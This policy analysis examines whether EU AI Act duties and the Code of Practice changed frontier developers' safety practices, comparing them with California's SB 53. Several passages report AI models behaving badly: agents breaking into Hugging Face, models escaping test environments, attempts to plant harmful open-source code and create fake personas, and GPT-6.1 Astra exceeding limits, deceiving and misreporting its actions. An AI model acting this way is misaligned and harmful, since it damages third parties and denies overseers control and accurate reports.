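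Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission could open formal investigations that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that, as of 6 December, the Commission said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the two companies' replies. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Commission could pursue that argument even if it could not prove that a company had failed to report a serious incident.

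By 10 September, the EU cybersecurity agency ENISA was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Cornelißen. This testing is separate from the AI Office's power to evaluate models for compliance with the Act.

A recall, the most drastic power, is badly suited to this kind of incident because it can't remove a model from the European market if the model was never on it. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin's AI Accountability Lab also warned that a provider can say it has fixed the problem or moved to a different model. He suggested that regulators clarify which safeguards they could require instead, such as limits on a model's internet access until the company solves the safety problem.

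### Can the AI Office check what companies tell it?

Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 staff just before enforcement began. A year earlier, the experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter had recommended that the Commission expand its AI safety unit to 100 people and the whole team implementing the Act to 200. The 36 and 100 figures may not cover exactly the same staff, but the gap is large.

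Thirty-six people can read reports from the few companies with the most advanced models and ask good questions, but they would find it much harder to repeat tests as large as OpenAI's automated attacks on Astra's safeguards. In an open letter to EU leaders, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers argued that the most demanding duties rely on companies' own declarations and that the EU should build the capacity to verify them. Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's negotiations on the Act, also says the AI Office needs more money, expertise and political backing.

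The AI Office has made it easier for outsiders to report problems to it. Mätzler lists a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on the models, as well as a lead scientific adviser to support testing. The Code's drafters had asked for a dedicated whistleblower channel in July 2025.

These channels could matter more than the unit's size. Independent researchers exposed the RubyGems incident and Hugging Face detected the July break-in. The AI Office could not have got the evidence they found from OpenAI's routine paperwork. A whistleblower could also tell the AI Office when a company first learned of an incident, which determines when the Code's deadlines begin.

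### Did practice change as enforcement approached?

Companies published several compliance documents in the weeks before 2 August 2026, including OpenAI's training-data summaries and a revision of Anthropic's compliance framework. OpenAI also published a statement on responsible AI in Europe on 31 July. The approaching deadline most likely explains the timing.

OpenAI's statement is much weaker evidence of safer practice. In it, the company describes its support for the Code, its work with European cyber agencies since May and its efforts to label AI-generated content. It also says its governance frameworks cover incident response, among other subjects. But the company does not mention the Hugging Face break-in, for which it had accepted responsibility ten days earlier, so readers could not learn from the statement how its incident policy had worked in the most important case so far.

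Developers changed their practices that summer. OpenAI paused the development and testing of its advanced models for two weeks and introduced stricter monitoring, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face* (2026). Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, as Faisal reports. These were changes in behaviour, not just in policy documents, but the break-ins explain them better than the enforcement date does. A developer whose models have just attacked another company has strong reasons to stop and check its tests, including protecting its reputation and avoiding lawsuits.

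OpenAI published its framework for reporting misaligned behaviour on 16 September, five days after the researchers revealed the RubyGems incident. By then it faced pressure from journalists, its own current and former staff, and the Commission, which had just warned companies that incident reports were "not just a tick-box". The Commission may have contributed to OpenAI's decision, but its influence cannot be separated from that of journalists and staff using the public record.

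### What a year without fines means for the evidence

Mätzler describes the AI Office's approach before August 2026 as very cooperative. This gave providers time to prepare, and some used it. But a year after the duties began, and despite informal reminders, more than 30 companies had still not satisfied the Commission on copyright and training data, even though a training-data summary is one of the easier documents to produce.

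If a developer changed little between August 2025 and August 2026, that is weak evidence that the rules don't work, because the developer may have been waiting until it could be fined. Changes made that year are also hard to interpret, because a company could have acted out of respect for the law, to prepare for fines it knew were coming, or for reasons unrelated to the EU.

The same year provides even weaker evidence of how often serious incidents happen. The RubyGems incident took place in May 2026, when OpenAI already had a duty to report serious incidents, and became public only because outsiders investigated it. A lack of known reports from other developers could mean that they had no serious incidents, did not detect them, or decided the duty did not apply.

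## Do developers that signed differ from those that declined?

Developers that signed the Code do not differ from the others in any simple way. The three companies with the best safety ratings signed all of it, but so did Mistral AI, which has the worst rating in the main public comparison. Meta declined, and its rating rose. Signing corresponds more closely to whether a company's documents list harmful manipulation among the risks it assesses. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI all signed the safety chapter and have since added this risk, while Meta has not.

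The Future of Life Institute explains in its overview that refusing to sign did not remove any of Meta's legal duties and only left it with one fewer way to show that it complies.

### How the companies scored

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) assesses nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains, such as risk assessment and information sharing, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Seven outside experts gave each company a letter grade for each domain they reviewed, and the institute averaged the grades on a scale where A is 4.0 and F is 0.

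Two earlier editions of the Future of Life Institute's index provide a baseline. *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* came out on 17 July 2025, two weeks before the EU duties began, and *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* followed in December.

| Company | Position on the Code | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 | Change since December |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signed in full | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 | −0.01 |
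| OpenAI | Signed in full | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 | −0.03 |
| Google DeepMind | Signed in full (Google) | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 | −0.07 |
| Meta | Declined | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 | +0.22 |
| Z.ai | Not a signatory | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 | −0.24 |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not a signatory | – | 0.98 | 0.87 | −0.11 |
| xAI | Signed the safety chapter | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 | −0.52 |
| DeepSeek | Not a signatory | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 | −0.55 |
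| Mistral AI | Signed in full | – | – | 0.33 | – |

Between December and July, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Mistral entered the index in last place. Meta's score improved more than the average for the three full signatories with earlier scores, whether measured from December or from July 2025. Since December, Meta has gained 0.22 points, while those signatories have lost an average of 0.04. Since July 2025, Meta has gained 0.26 and the signatories an average of 0.15.

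Signatories still score higher on average, but they also did before the obligations took effect. In July 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind averaged 1.48 points more than Meta, Z.ai and DeepSeek. A year later, the gap between the same two groups was 1.43 points.

### Why the scores can't measure the Code's effect

Meta is the only company in the index that publicly refused the whole Code, so anything else that happened at Meta that year could explain its rise. Meta also became subject to SB 53 in January 2026, between the index's last two editions.

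The scores are also noisy. DeepSeek's score rose from 0.37 to 1.02 and then fell to 0.47 within a year, and its safety practices are unlikely to have improved and then worsened that quickly. Reviewers decide for themselves how much each indicator matters, and not every reviewer grades every domain. An average change of 0.04 points is therefore very weak evidence that safety practices changed.

The indicators changed too. The latest edition adds two, on military use and on how companies respond to major safety incidents. Many of the others, such as user privacy, have little to do with the Code's safety chapter. One indicator is whether a company signed the Code, which gives signatories a small advantage by definition. Another is whether it answered the institute's survey. xAI did not, for the first time since the index began, so part of its fall may be due to the missing response rather than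 its safety work.

Two domains, risk assessment and safety frameworks, are closer to what the Code regulates. The table shows how the grades changed between December 2025 and July 2026 for the five companies with published frameworks.

| Company | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B to C+ | C+ to B- |
| OpenAI | B to C+ | C+, unchanged |
| Google DeepMind | C+, unchanged | C+ to C |
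| Meta | D to D+ | D+ to C- |
| xAI | D to D- | D+ to D |

Meta is the only company that improved in both domains, though it started from a low level. Reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened earlier promises to pause, so companies that signed did not differ from those that declined on that point.

### Meta: a fuller framework without manipulation

On 8 April 2026, Meta replaced its Frontier AI Framework with the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. Meta's announcement, *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), describes the new framework as broader and more rigorous than the original.

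The biggest addition is loss of control. Meta concentrates on two ways it could happen: the company can no longer evaluate a model's safety before release, or can no longer monitor the model in use. Meta also promises to publish a preparedness report with each major release, covering test results, safeguards and the reasons for release. It will test its models against a separate "model spec" that describes how they should behave. It will also regularly assess catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models and, "as appropriate", send summaries to the authorities.

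Some of Meta's tests have precise cut-offs. In cybersecurity, Meta gives a model ten attempts at each of a set of simple hacking challenges. If the model solves fewer than 75% in every category, Meta concludes that the model poses at most moderate risk. Otherwise, Meta provisionally rates it "high" and holds back the planned deployment until it has run more realistic tests. One of the index's reviewers complained that Meta had not disclosed its thresholds, which is only partly right.

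Meta's example for biological weapons is less reassuring. A model that needs safeguards must refuse or safely answer at least 80% of the requests in the BioTIER benchmark, but the minimum falls to 40% when testers use a typical set of attacks. A model could therefore pass even if those attacks got past its safeguards on 60% of the requests. Meta says it may set higher thresholds for more capable models.

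Meta's framework also assigns responsibility more clearly than those of several signatories. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't name an owner for each risk in their public frameworks. At Meta, the Director of Alignment and Risk carries out the assessments and writes the reports, and the Chief AI Officer oversees the process and approves releases. Meta also promises the director enough "human, financial, and computational resources", which is close to what the Code's Commitment 8 requires. But the arrangement lacks independence. Reviewers noted that Meta's board has no specified power over deployment decisions, and the Chief AI Officer may be under pressure to release models.

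Meta has applied the framework to real releases. The *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* covers tests in all three of the framework's risk areas and the evidence behind the decision to launch. When Meta added a mode in which several agents work on a problem together, it tested the mode separately and concluded that the risk levels had not changed (*Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report*). In July, Meta (2026) reported that Muse Spark 1.1 had reached the "high" level before safeguards, though not for loss of control. It released the model after judging that its safeguards had reduced the risk to moderate or lower.

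Meta's list of risks leaves out manipulation and radiological and nuclear weapons. Meta includes a risk only if the harm is plausible, catastrophic, impossible without general-purpose AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Manipulation often works gradually, so it is difficult to include under the last condition. Meta says it handles gradual harms through other processes. One of its cyber scenarios covers large-scale scams, which involve deceiving people, but it does not cover attempts to influence elections or public officials.

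Meta also loosened an older commitment. According to METR, Meta's 2025 framework included a condition for halting development. Under the new framework, a model at the "critical" level triggers a measure called "Develop with Mitigations", and work can continue if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels".

Meta's changes have good explanations that do not involve the EU. Fortune (2026) reported that Meta had spent nine months rebuilding its AI systems from the ground up before it released Muse Spark. That was a natural time to rewrite its safety process. Meta's emphasis on catastrophic risk and its assessments of internal use also fit SB 53.

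### xAI: the Code's terms, but no public thresholds

xAI had little in place before August 2025. In February of that year, xAI (2025) published a draft framework that applied only to future models not yet in development, and promised an update within three months. In July, it released Grok 4 without publishing any safety tests, according to Fortune (2025). Grok 3, an earlier model, was already on CSET's list of examples of models with systemic risk.

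In a framework dated 20 August, 18 days after the EU duties began, xAI (2025) set two numerical conditions for releasing a model. One was the limit on dishonest answers, and the other was that a model had to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. The framework also named the benchmarks xAI used for dangerous knowledge and hacking. Within weeks, Drew published an article titled *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*.

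In December, xAI (2025) issued a version that it said complied with California's SB 53, but it kept both numerical limits and most of the wording. The main change was to the definition of a catastrophe, which went from more than 100 deaths to SB 53's threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Both versions also count damage of more than $1 billion.

The Code's influence is much easier to see in 2026. In April, xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) included an assessment of harmful manipulation, which was not a risk category in the December framework. The Code is the most likely reason, as with Anthropic and OpenAI.

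Then, in a framework that took effect on 30 June, about a month before enforcement began, xAI (2026) adopted all four of the Code's risks and cited the Code as their source. xAI now promises to:

- write scenarios of how each risk could lead to harm;
- estimate the probability and severity of the harm;
- repeat the full assessment at least once a year;
- state which attackers its security should withstand;
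- release a model only if the risks are acceptable, with a safety margin.

xAI's new framework omits some of the most useful parts of the old one, including both numerical limits, the named benchmarks, and a detailed list of the steps towards a biological or chemical weapon that xAI's models should not help with. xAI refers to risk tiers but does not define any. It names manipulation as one of four main risks but describes how it handles only the other three. It also removed a section on public transparency and outside review, although that section had mostly listed things xAI "may publish".

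xAI may have put measurable tiers in the version it sends to the AI Office. But the new framework gives outsiders nothing they can check for themselves, as they could with the old limit on dishonesty.

xAI's framework shows one change in safeguards. In December, xAI relied on its models' basic training to refuse requests for help with cyberattacks, because outside tests had found the models less capable than human professionals. By June, it considered frontier models capable of giving attackers meaningful help, and described filters, monitoring and training against jailbreaks. The models' greater capability explains this change better than the Code does.

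The index's score for xAI does not reflect the June framework because the reviewers' evidence cutoff was four weeks earlier. The reviewers had criticised xAI for having no procedure linking its thresholds to model release decisions. The June framework makes acceptable risk a condition of release, which addresses part of that criticism on paper, but it does not specify xAI's thresholds or who makes the decision.

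### Mistral: a signatory without a public framework

Mistral AI signed the whole Code, but the Future of Life Institute found no published safety framework from the company as of 3 June 2026. It is unclear whether Mistral has published one since. The company had promised one at the 2024 Seoul summit, but METR's list still did not include it in December 2025. Reviewers also criticised Mistral's leaders for playing down the risks of advanced AI.

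The missing document would matter under the Code only if Mistral has a model in the systemic-risk tier. The best candidate is Mistral Large 4, which Mistral released as a preview on 6 October 2026. It has 1 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active at a time. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per active parameter for each token of data:

6 × 49 billion × number of tokens = 10^25

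By this estimate, the model would cross the threshold at about 34 trillion tokens. That is a plausible amount for a large model, and any further training would add to the total. Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report* quotes the statement "We do not communicate on our training datasets" from a company help page, so outsiders may not be able to find out the number of tokens. The size bands in the public training-data summary are also too wide to show whether the model crossed the threshold.

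Even if Large 4 is in the tier, the lack of a public framework would not prove a breach, because Mistral could have sent its framework only to the AI Office.

This gap is still significant for Large 4. Mistral promotes the model for coding and cybersecurity, and released its weights on October 29 (Nolan, 2026, *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*). Users can retrain an open model to remove its safeguards, and Mistral can't take back the copies they have downloaded. A public account of how Mistral tested the model's hacking abilities would therefore be especially useful.

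Like the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai, Mistral has no published framework, which makes it closer to them in this respect than to the other large signatories. The institute attributes the Chinese developers' grades largely to Chinese regulation rather than to voluntary safety work.

### What best explains the differences?

A company's practice before August 2025 is the best predictor of its current score. Six of the seven companies in the July 2025 index were in the same relative order a year later, and only xAI had moved. Some of this stability may come from reviewers being slow to change their opinion of a company. But the documents also show that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had the strongest testing programmes before the duties began and still do.

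Company size is a poor explanation. Google, Meta and Alibaba all have many more employees than Anthropic, and all score lower.

Exposure to US law fits one part of the pattern well, since the five companies with published frameworks are all American and the four without are not. According to TensorFeed, the heaviest duties in California's SB 53 apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million and a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Mistral Large 4 is probably well below that compute threshold, since reaching it would have required training on about 340 trillion tokens. But all five American companies had published a framework or a draft by March 2025, six months before California passed the law, so SB 53 can't explain why they first wrote their frameworks, though it can help explain why they updated them.

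Signing the Code does not explain the overall scores well, because Mistral and xAI both signed and are near the bottom. It better explains which risks companies name. SB 53 applies to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, xAI and Meta, and does not list manipulation. The four that signed the Code's safety chapter all added manipulation to their frameworks after August 2025, while Meta, which declined to sign, did not. This is the best evidence in the comparison that signing made a difference, but it depends on only one company that declined. Meta's criteria favour sudden or irreversible harms, so it might have left manipulation out even if it had signed.

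## How much of the change is due to the EU rules?

The EU rules probably explain several specific changes, mostly in what developers document and report. The clearest examples are the naming of manipulation as a risk, OpenAI's oversight arrangements for Europe and the public summaries of training data. Security incidents and more capable models better explain the biggest changes in how developers handled their models in 2026. In other cases, California's SB 53 required much the same thing as the EU rules, so it is hard to attribute the change to either law alone.

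The effect of the EU rules is the difference between what developers did and what they would have done without the rules. Nobody can observe this counterfactual, so estimating it means imagining a world without the EU rules but with SB 53, the Hugging Face break-in and everything else that influenced developers. A change that would have happened in that world too is not an effect of the EU rules, even if a developer made it on the day they took effect. The rules can also have an effect when nothing appears to change, by stopping a developer from dropping a safeguard.

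### Other reasons for developers to change

Safety frameworks were already spreading before August 2025. *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), a dataset of rules and compliance cases, reproduces a finding from California's SB 53 that major developers had already made publishing frameworks "an industry best practice", although the legislature complained that not all of them reported enough. Anthropic likewise described much of its compliance framework as an evolution of practices it had followed for years. Some of the progress since 2025 would therefore probably have happened without new laws. But OpenAI had weakened many of its commitments in April 2025, so without the EU rules some companies might have done less than before.

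More capable models gave developers a separate reason to strengthen their safeguards. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had critical cyber capabilities (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). It expanded its safety testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI attributes the stronger protections at Astra's launch to the "Critical" level in its own Preparedness Framework. The journalist Deepa Seetharaman reported that Astra had not been involved in the Hugging Face break-in but still needed extra precautions because of its abilities. The break-in and Astra's abilities therefore gave OpenAI two reasons to act that summer, and either might have been enough.

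Other companies had similar warnings. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) mentions that models at Anthropic and Meta had also escaped their test environments. The UK's AI Security Institute had recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cyber tests. In some of them, a model tried to set up false personas online or to slip harmful code into open-source software. Meta had declined to sign the Code, so at least one non-signatory also had a reason to tighten its tests.

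The US government also intervened in particular releases. In April 2026, Anthropic gave only a small group of cybersecurity partners access to Mythos Preview because of the model's hacking abilities. The White House then considered reviewing the most capable models before release, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report by the Washington think tank CSIS. But the White House's June executive order made these reviews voluntary. The government's testing centre, CAISI, already had agreements to test Anthropic's and OpenAI's models before release, and added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. On 12 June, the government issued an export-control directive that blocked non-US citizens from accessing Mythos and Fable.

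These steps could help explain why developers released models in stages or gave government testers early access. But Anthropic had restricted Mythos before the directive, and Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that OpenAI initially limited Astra to businesses so that they could fix vulnerabilities. US restrictions on particular models also do little to explain why a company would add manipulation to its list of risks or give an Irish board new duties.

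Lawsuits mostly discourage developers from disclosing information. Wan and colleagues point out that copyright cases discourage them from describing their training data, and that reporting a model's risks could expose them to claims from people the model harms. Shen and colleagues argue that a developer may even find it rational to break a disclosure rule if complying would expose it to more serious liability under copyright or privacy law. Without the EU rules, developers might therefore have published even less about their data than they did in 2025. If so, the rules had a larger effect than OpenAI's vague summaries suggest.

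There is much less evidence about the effect of customer demand. OpenAI lists ISO 27001 certification and SOC 2 audits among its security measures, and software suppliers often obtain these to reassure business customers. Customer demand may explain some security audits and documentation, but it probably doesn't explain why a company would define risk tiers for loss of control.

Some of the EU's influence may also have come before the duties began. Developers could read drafts of the Code from late 2024, and any changes they made in response would look like existing practice in a before-and-after comparison, which would then understate the effect of the rules. But developers did not prepare for everything in the drafts. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework in April 2025, when the Code was already in its third draft.

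### How the Code differs from SB 53

California's SB 53 is the hardest rival explanation to rule out because it covers many of the same companies and subjects. The governor signed it in late September 2025, about eight weeks after the EU duties began. According to *Governing Frontier AI* (Tran, 2025), OpenAI, Meta and Google had lobbied against it, and Anthropic was the only major developer to support it openly.

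Other states followed. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, has nearly the same text as SB 53 but requires companies to report safety incidents within 72 hours and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). Illinois has approved a law requiring outside evaluations.

The table compares SB 53 with the Code's safety chapter. It draws mainly on CSIS and on *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), a guide to writing risk reports that satisfy both SB 53 and the Code.

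| Subject | The Code's safety chapter | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Voluntary, though the AI Act's duties apply to every provider | Binding |
| Who is covered | Signatories with systemic-risk models, normally above 10^25 operations | Most duties apply to developers with revenue above $500 million and a model above 10^26 operations |
| Risks named | CBRN weapons, cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and serious crimes with little human oversight, loss of control |
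| Scale of harm | Includes harm to health, rights, infrastructure and society | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage |
| Framework | Full copy to the AI Office; public summary only if necessary | Public, with redactions |
| Outside evaluators | Required, with exemptions | Optional, but developers must disclose whether they used any |
| Internal use | Described in the Model Report | Risk summaries to the state, normally every three months |
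| Incident deadlines | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Framework changes | Changelog, and a copy to the AI Office within five business days | New version and justification published within 30 days |

The Code gives a regulator more information than SB 53 does, but gives the public less. It is also stricter about what a company's plan must contain, requiring measurable risk tiers and safety margins. Delaney and colleagues note that SB 53 sets no minimum standard for the plan, so a company can comply by describing a weak approach and following it. Stelling and colleagues add that it is legally unclear what would count as violating a framework.

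Neither the Code nor SB 53 sets stricter incident-reporting deadlines in every case. CSIS writes that developers have longer to report under the EU rules than under most US bills, but compared with SB 53, they have longer only when people are in immediate danger. Developers would have five days under the Code and 15 days under SB 53 to report a serious cybersecurity breach that threatened nobody's life, if it was reportable at all.

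The EU rules also cover more models than SB 53. CSIS cites estimates from the research group Epoch AI, which in May 2026 tracked three models above 10^26 operations and around fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. The three largest came from xAI and OpenAI, so on these figures SB 53's main duties would apply to only two companies. The true number is probably higher, since Anthropic has published a framework to comply with SB 53, and outside estimates can easily miss a model because companies often keep their training compute secret.

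The two sets of rules also have common origins. CSIS argues that they developed together and that California did not simply copy Europe. Yoshua Bengio, an AI researcher, supported an earlier Californian bill and then chaired a working group on the Code. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford was a vice-chair of another working group and co-wrote the expert report that influenced SB 53. Californian and EU drafters both took ideas from a 2023 US executive order, including a compute threshold. It is therefore reasonable to assume that California would have passed something like SB 53 without the EU rules, although the overlap in people can't show how much each law influenced the other.

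### Which changes point to the EU?

The differences between the EU rules and SB 53 can help identify what caused a change. If developers start doing something that only the EU rules require, those rules are the most likely cause. If SB 53 requires it too, the change alone doesn't show which law mattered, and it might have happened without the EU rules. If neither requires it, something else probably caused it. The table applies this test to changes since August 2025.

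| Change | EU rules | SB 53 | Cause | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI name manipulation as a risk | Required | Not required | Likely EU | Only the Code lists it, though Google also had its own research |
| OpenAI's Irish board oversees systemic risk | Oversight required | No European board required | Likely EU | OpenAI gives it this role "for EU purposes" |
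| OpenAI decides every six months whether to update Model Reports | Six-monthly updates required, with exceptions | No such schedule | Likely EU | OpenAI's exceptions closely match the Code's |
| Developers publish training-data summaries on the EU template | Required by the Act | Not required | Likely EU | OpenAI published several just before fines became possible |
| Google estimates potential harm from Gemini 3 Pro | Required | Risk assessment required, but not this method | Likely EU, less certain | Such estimates were rare before, but Google was already revising its framework |
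| OpenAI and Anthropic publish frameworks for regulators | Framework required, publication limited | Publication required | Shared | OpenAI says its document serves both laws |
| Google adds tracked capability levels | Measurable tiers required, but not these levels | Not required in this form | Unclear | Google already had higher levels |
| Companies weaken commitments to pause | Not required | Not required | Other | Anthropic blames competition |
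| OpenAI monitors models more closely during training | Partly covered | Partly covered | Other | It followed a break-in and a cyber finding |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Required if OpenAI judges the risk unacceptable | Required if OpenAI's framework calls for it | Other | OpenAI cited its own standards |

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework provides the clearest evidence because it often names the law a passage is meant to satisfy. The company's main promise to update Model Reports covers only models subject to the AI Act, and one of the exceptions cites an appendix of the EU Code. The company also promises a remediation plan specifically for the Code. However, these are changes to written procedures, and the framework contains no example of the Irish board questioning a release.

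The same document's figures for severe harm and its list of autonomous crimes also show the influence of SB 53. The EU rules therefore don't account for the whole document, even though OpenAI also uses it as the public summary of its Framework.

The evidence on manipulation is stronger because it comes from four companies. Google is the least certain case, since it might have set a threshold without the EU rules, perhaps later.

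California could also have prompted the training-data summaries, because another of its laws, AB 2013, requires developers to publish documentation about training data. According to the CalMatters page on SB 53, that requirement covers systems released or substantially modified since January 2022. But AB 2013 doesn't explain why developers used the European Commission's template, or why OpenAI published its summaries so close to the enforcement date. The EU rules probably led developers to publish these particular documents, even if they would have published some information about their data for California anyway.

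Mistral provides a rough check on whether the Code led companies to publish their frameworks. It signed the whole Code but is probably below SB 53's compute threshold, and the Future of Life Institute found no public framework from it in June 2026. This is consistent with the Code having little effect on publication. SB 53 came too late to explain the first American frameworks, but it more likely matters because companies can no longer withdraw them without breaking the law.

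It is hard to tell how much Google's tracked levels are due to the Code, because the Code requires tiers but doesn't specify how many a company needs or where to set them. Google could have argued that its existing critical levels were enough. It may have added the lower, tracked levels to satisfy the AI Office, to catch dangerous abilities earlier, or both.

The laws might also have encouraged companies to weaken some commitments. Companies that face fines for breaking their own frameworks have a reason to avoid precise promises, especially while it is unclear what counts as a violation. This could help explain why xAI removed its numerical limits in June 2026, although it had kept them in the framework it wrote for SB 53 six months earlier. It is a poor explanation for Anthropic's decision on pausing, because Anthropic had made that promise in its voluntary policy.

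### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October 2026. On 28 September, after a report in the Wall Street Journal, it confirmed that it would not release the model. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray 2026: *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond its instructions without checking back.

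Jain said that the model had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within authorised limits and the other of whether it accurately reported what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*). The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026), an account of the Journal's story, attributes the decision to the company's own standards.

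OpenAI's cancellation of a planned launch is much stronger evidence of a working safety process than a new paragraph in a framework. The reasons it gave suggest causes other than the EU rules, though a study based only on dates might credit the rules because the cancellation came eight weeks after the Commission's enforcement powers began. OpenAI had found specific failures in its own tests, and its agents had already caused several public incidents that summer by exceeding their instructions. Releasing a model that was worse at following limits would have been a serious risk to its reputation and its customers.

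The EU rules could still have contributed. Signatories write their own criteria for acceptable risk, so the standard that GPT-6.1 Astra failed might also be in the Framework that OpenAI gave the AI Office. The Commission had also publicly told developers earlier that month to get their house in order. But OpenAI would probably have shelved the model anyway, and there is no public evidence that the EU was the main cause.

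### What can research establish so far?

In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) judged that the effectiveness of safety frameworks was uncertain. Outsiders had done little to assess whether developers followed them, partly because most frameworks were recent, public information was scarce and there were no standardised external audits. It was therefore too early to tell whether the EU rules had made the frameworks more effective. Two empirical studies since then, one on framework revisions and one on mentions of the AI Act, provide useful data but do not estimate the effect of the rules.

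The simplest approach is to compare practice before and after a rule takes effect. Zhu did this for SB 53 by dividing framework revisions at 1 January 2026. On the strict measure, companies did not clearly announce 60% of the material changes made before that date and 67% of those made after it. The share of changes to existing commitments that weakened, removed or moved them fell slightly, from 78% to 72%. Dividing Zhu's figures at August 2025, when the EU duties began, gives 56% not clearly announced before and 68% after. Neither comparison suggests that the laws made companies more open about revisions, and Zhu makes no causal claim. However, only eight revisions in total came with an explanation, and the mix of companies differs between the periods.

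The most useful period for studying the EU rules is August to December 2025, when the EU duties applied and California's SB 53 did not. Google added its manipulation threshold in that period, about a week before the governor signed SB 53, and published its harm estimates for Gemini 3 Pro in November. By then, though, developers knew that SB 53 was coming. The start of enforcement on 2 August 2026 is even less useful as a dividing line. OpenAI announced its concerns about Astra's cyber capabilities five days later, but it was responding to test results.

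Comparing signatories with companies that declined to sign avoids some of these problems, because events that affect the whole industry should affect both groups. But Meta is the only large Western developer that declined, and it has the same legal duties under the Act as the signatories. If the Act improved practice at Meta too, the comparison would miss that effect. Companies also chose whether to sign, and those that already met most of the Code had less reason to refuse.

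Researchers can also look for references to the law in developers' documents. For *Studying AI Act Mentions*, Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026) searched Hugging Face for the AI Act's name, number and abbreviations. They collected more than 4.2 million repository cards, which describe models, datasets and applications, along with discussions and edit records. Two people read the matches and sorted them by type. Only 1,394 cards (0.033%) contained a relevant mention. In 1,129 of those, the owner made a statement about compliance or who was responsible for it, often in a sentence or two and without explaining how the project complied.

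This is weak evidence that developers ignored the law. Many projects on Hugging Face are not general-purpose models, and developers can comply without mentioning the Act. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues similarly note that companies may deal with compliance elsewhere because it is legally sensitive. The study also provides little evidence about the few companies with systemic-risk models, which do much of their reporting in private.

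The search did find some statements that directly attribute changes to the Act. One edit record, for example, gives the Act's audit-trail requirements as the reason for a change. The owners of Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1, two image-generation models, wrote that they had withdrawn support for them partly to prepare for the Act's requirements in 2026, though they also wanted to simplify their range of models. Retiring an old model also differs from testing it more carefully or adding safeguards.

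Copied wording can be just as hard to interpret. OpenAI's framework uses "systemic risk" for both the EU's systemic risks and California's catastrophic risks, so counting the phrase would overestimate the EU's influence. In its compliance framework, Anthropic promises to justify changes within 30 days. Zhu traces that promise almost word for word to SB 53, though Anthropic also appears to use the document for EU compliance.

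Interviews could reveal why a company made a change, especially if researchers spoke to the engineers and lawyers who proposed it. But employees may be bound by confidentiality, and a company may want to tell regulators that the law improved its practice while telling customers that it was always careful. Public positions can also change quickly. OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025 and called for binding national rules a year later, as Euronews' *OpenAI makes U-turn and calls for binding national AI safety rules* (2026) reported. Internal documents from the time of a decision would therefore be better evidence than later interviews, particularly if they showed what a team had planned before its lawyers raised the EU rules.
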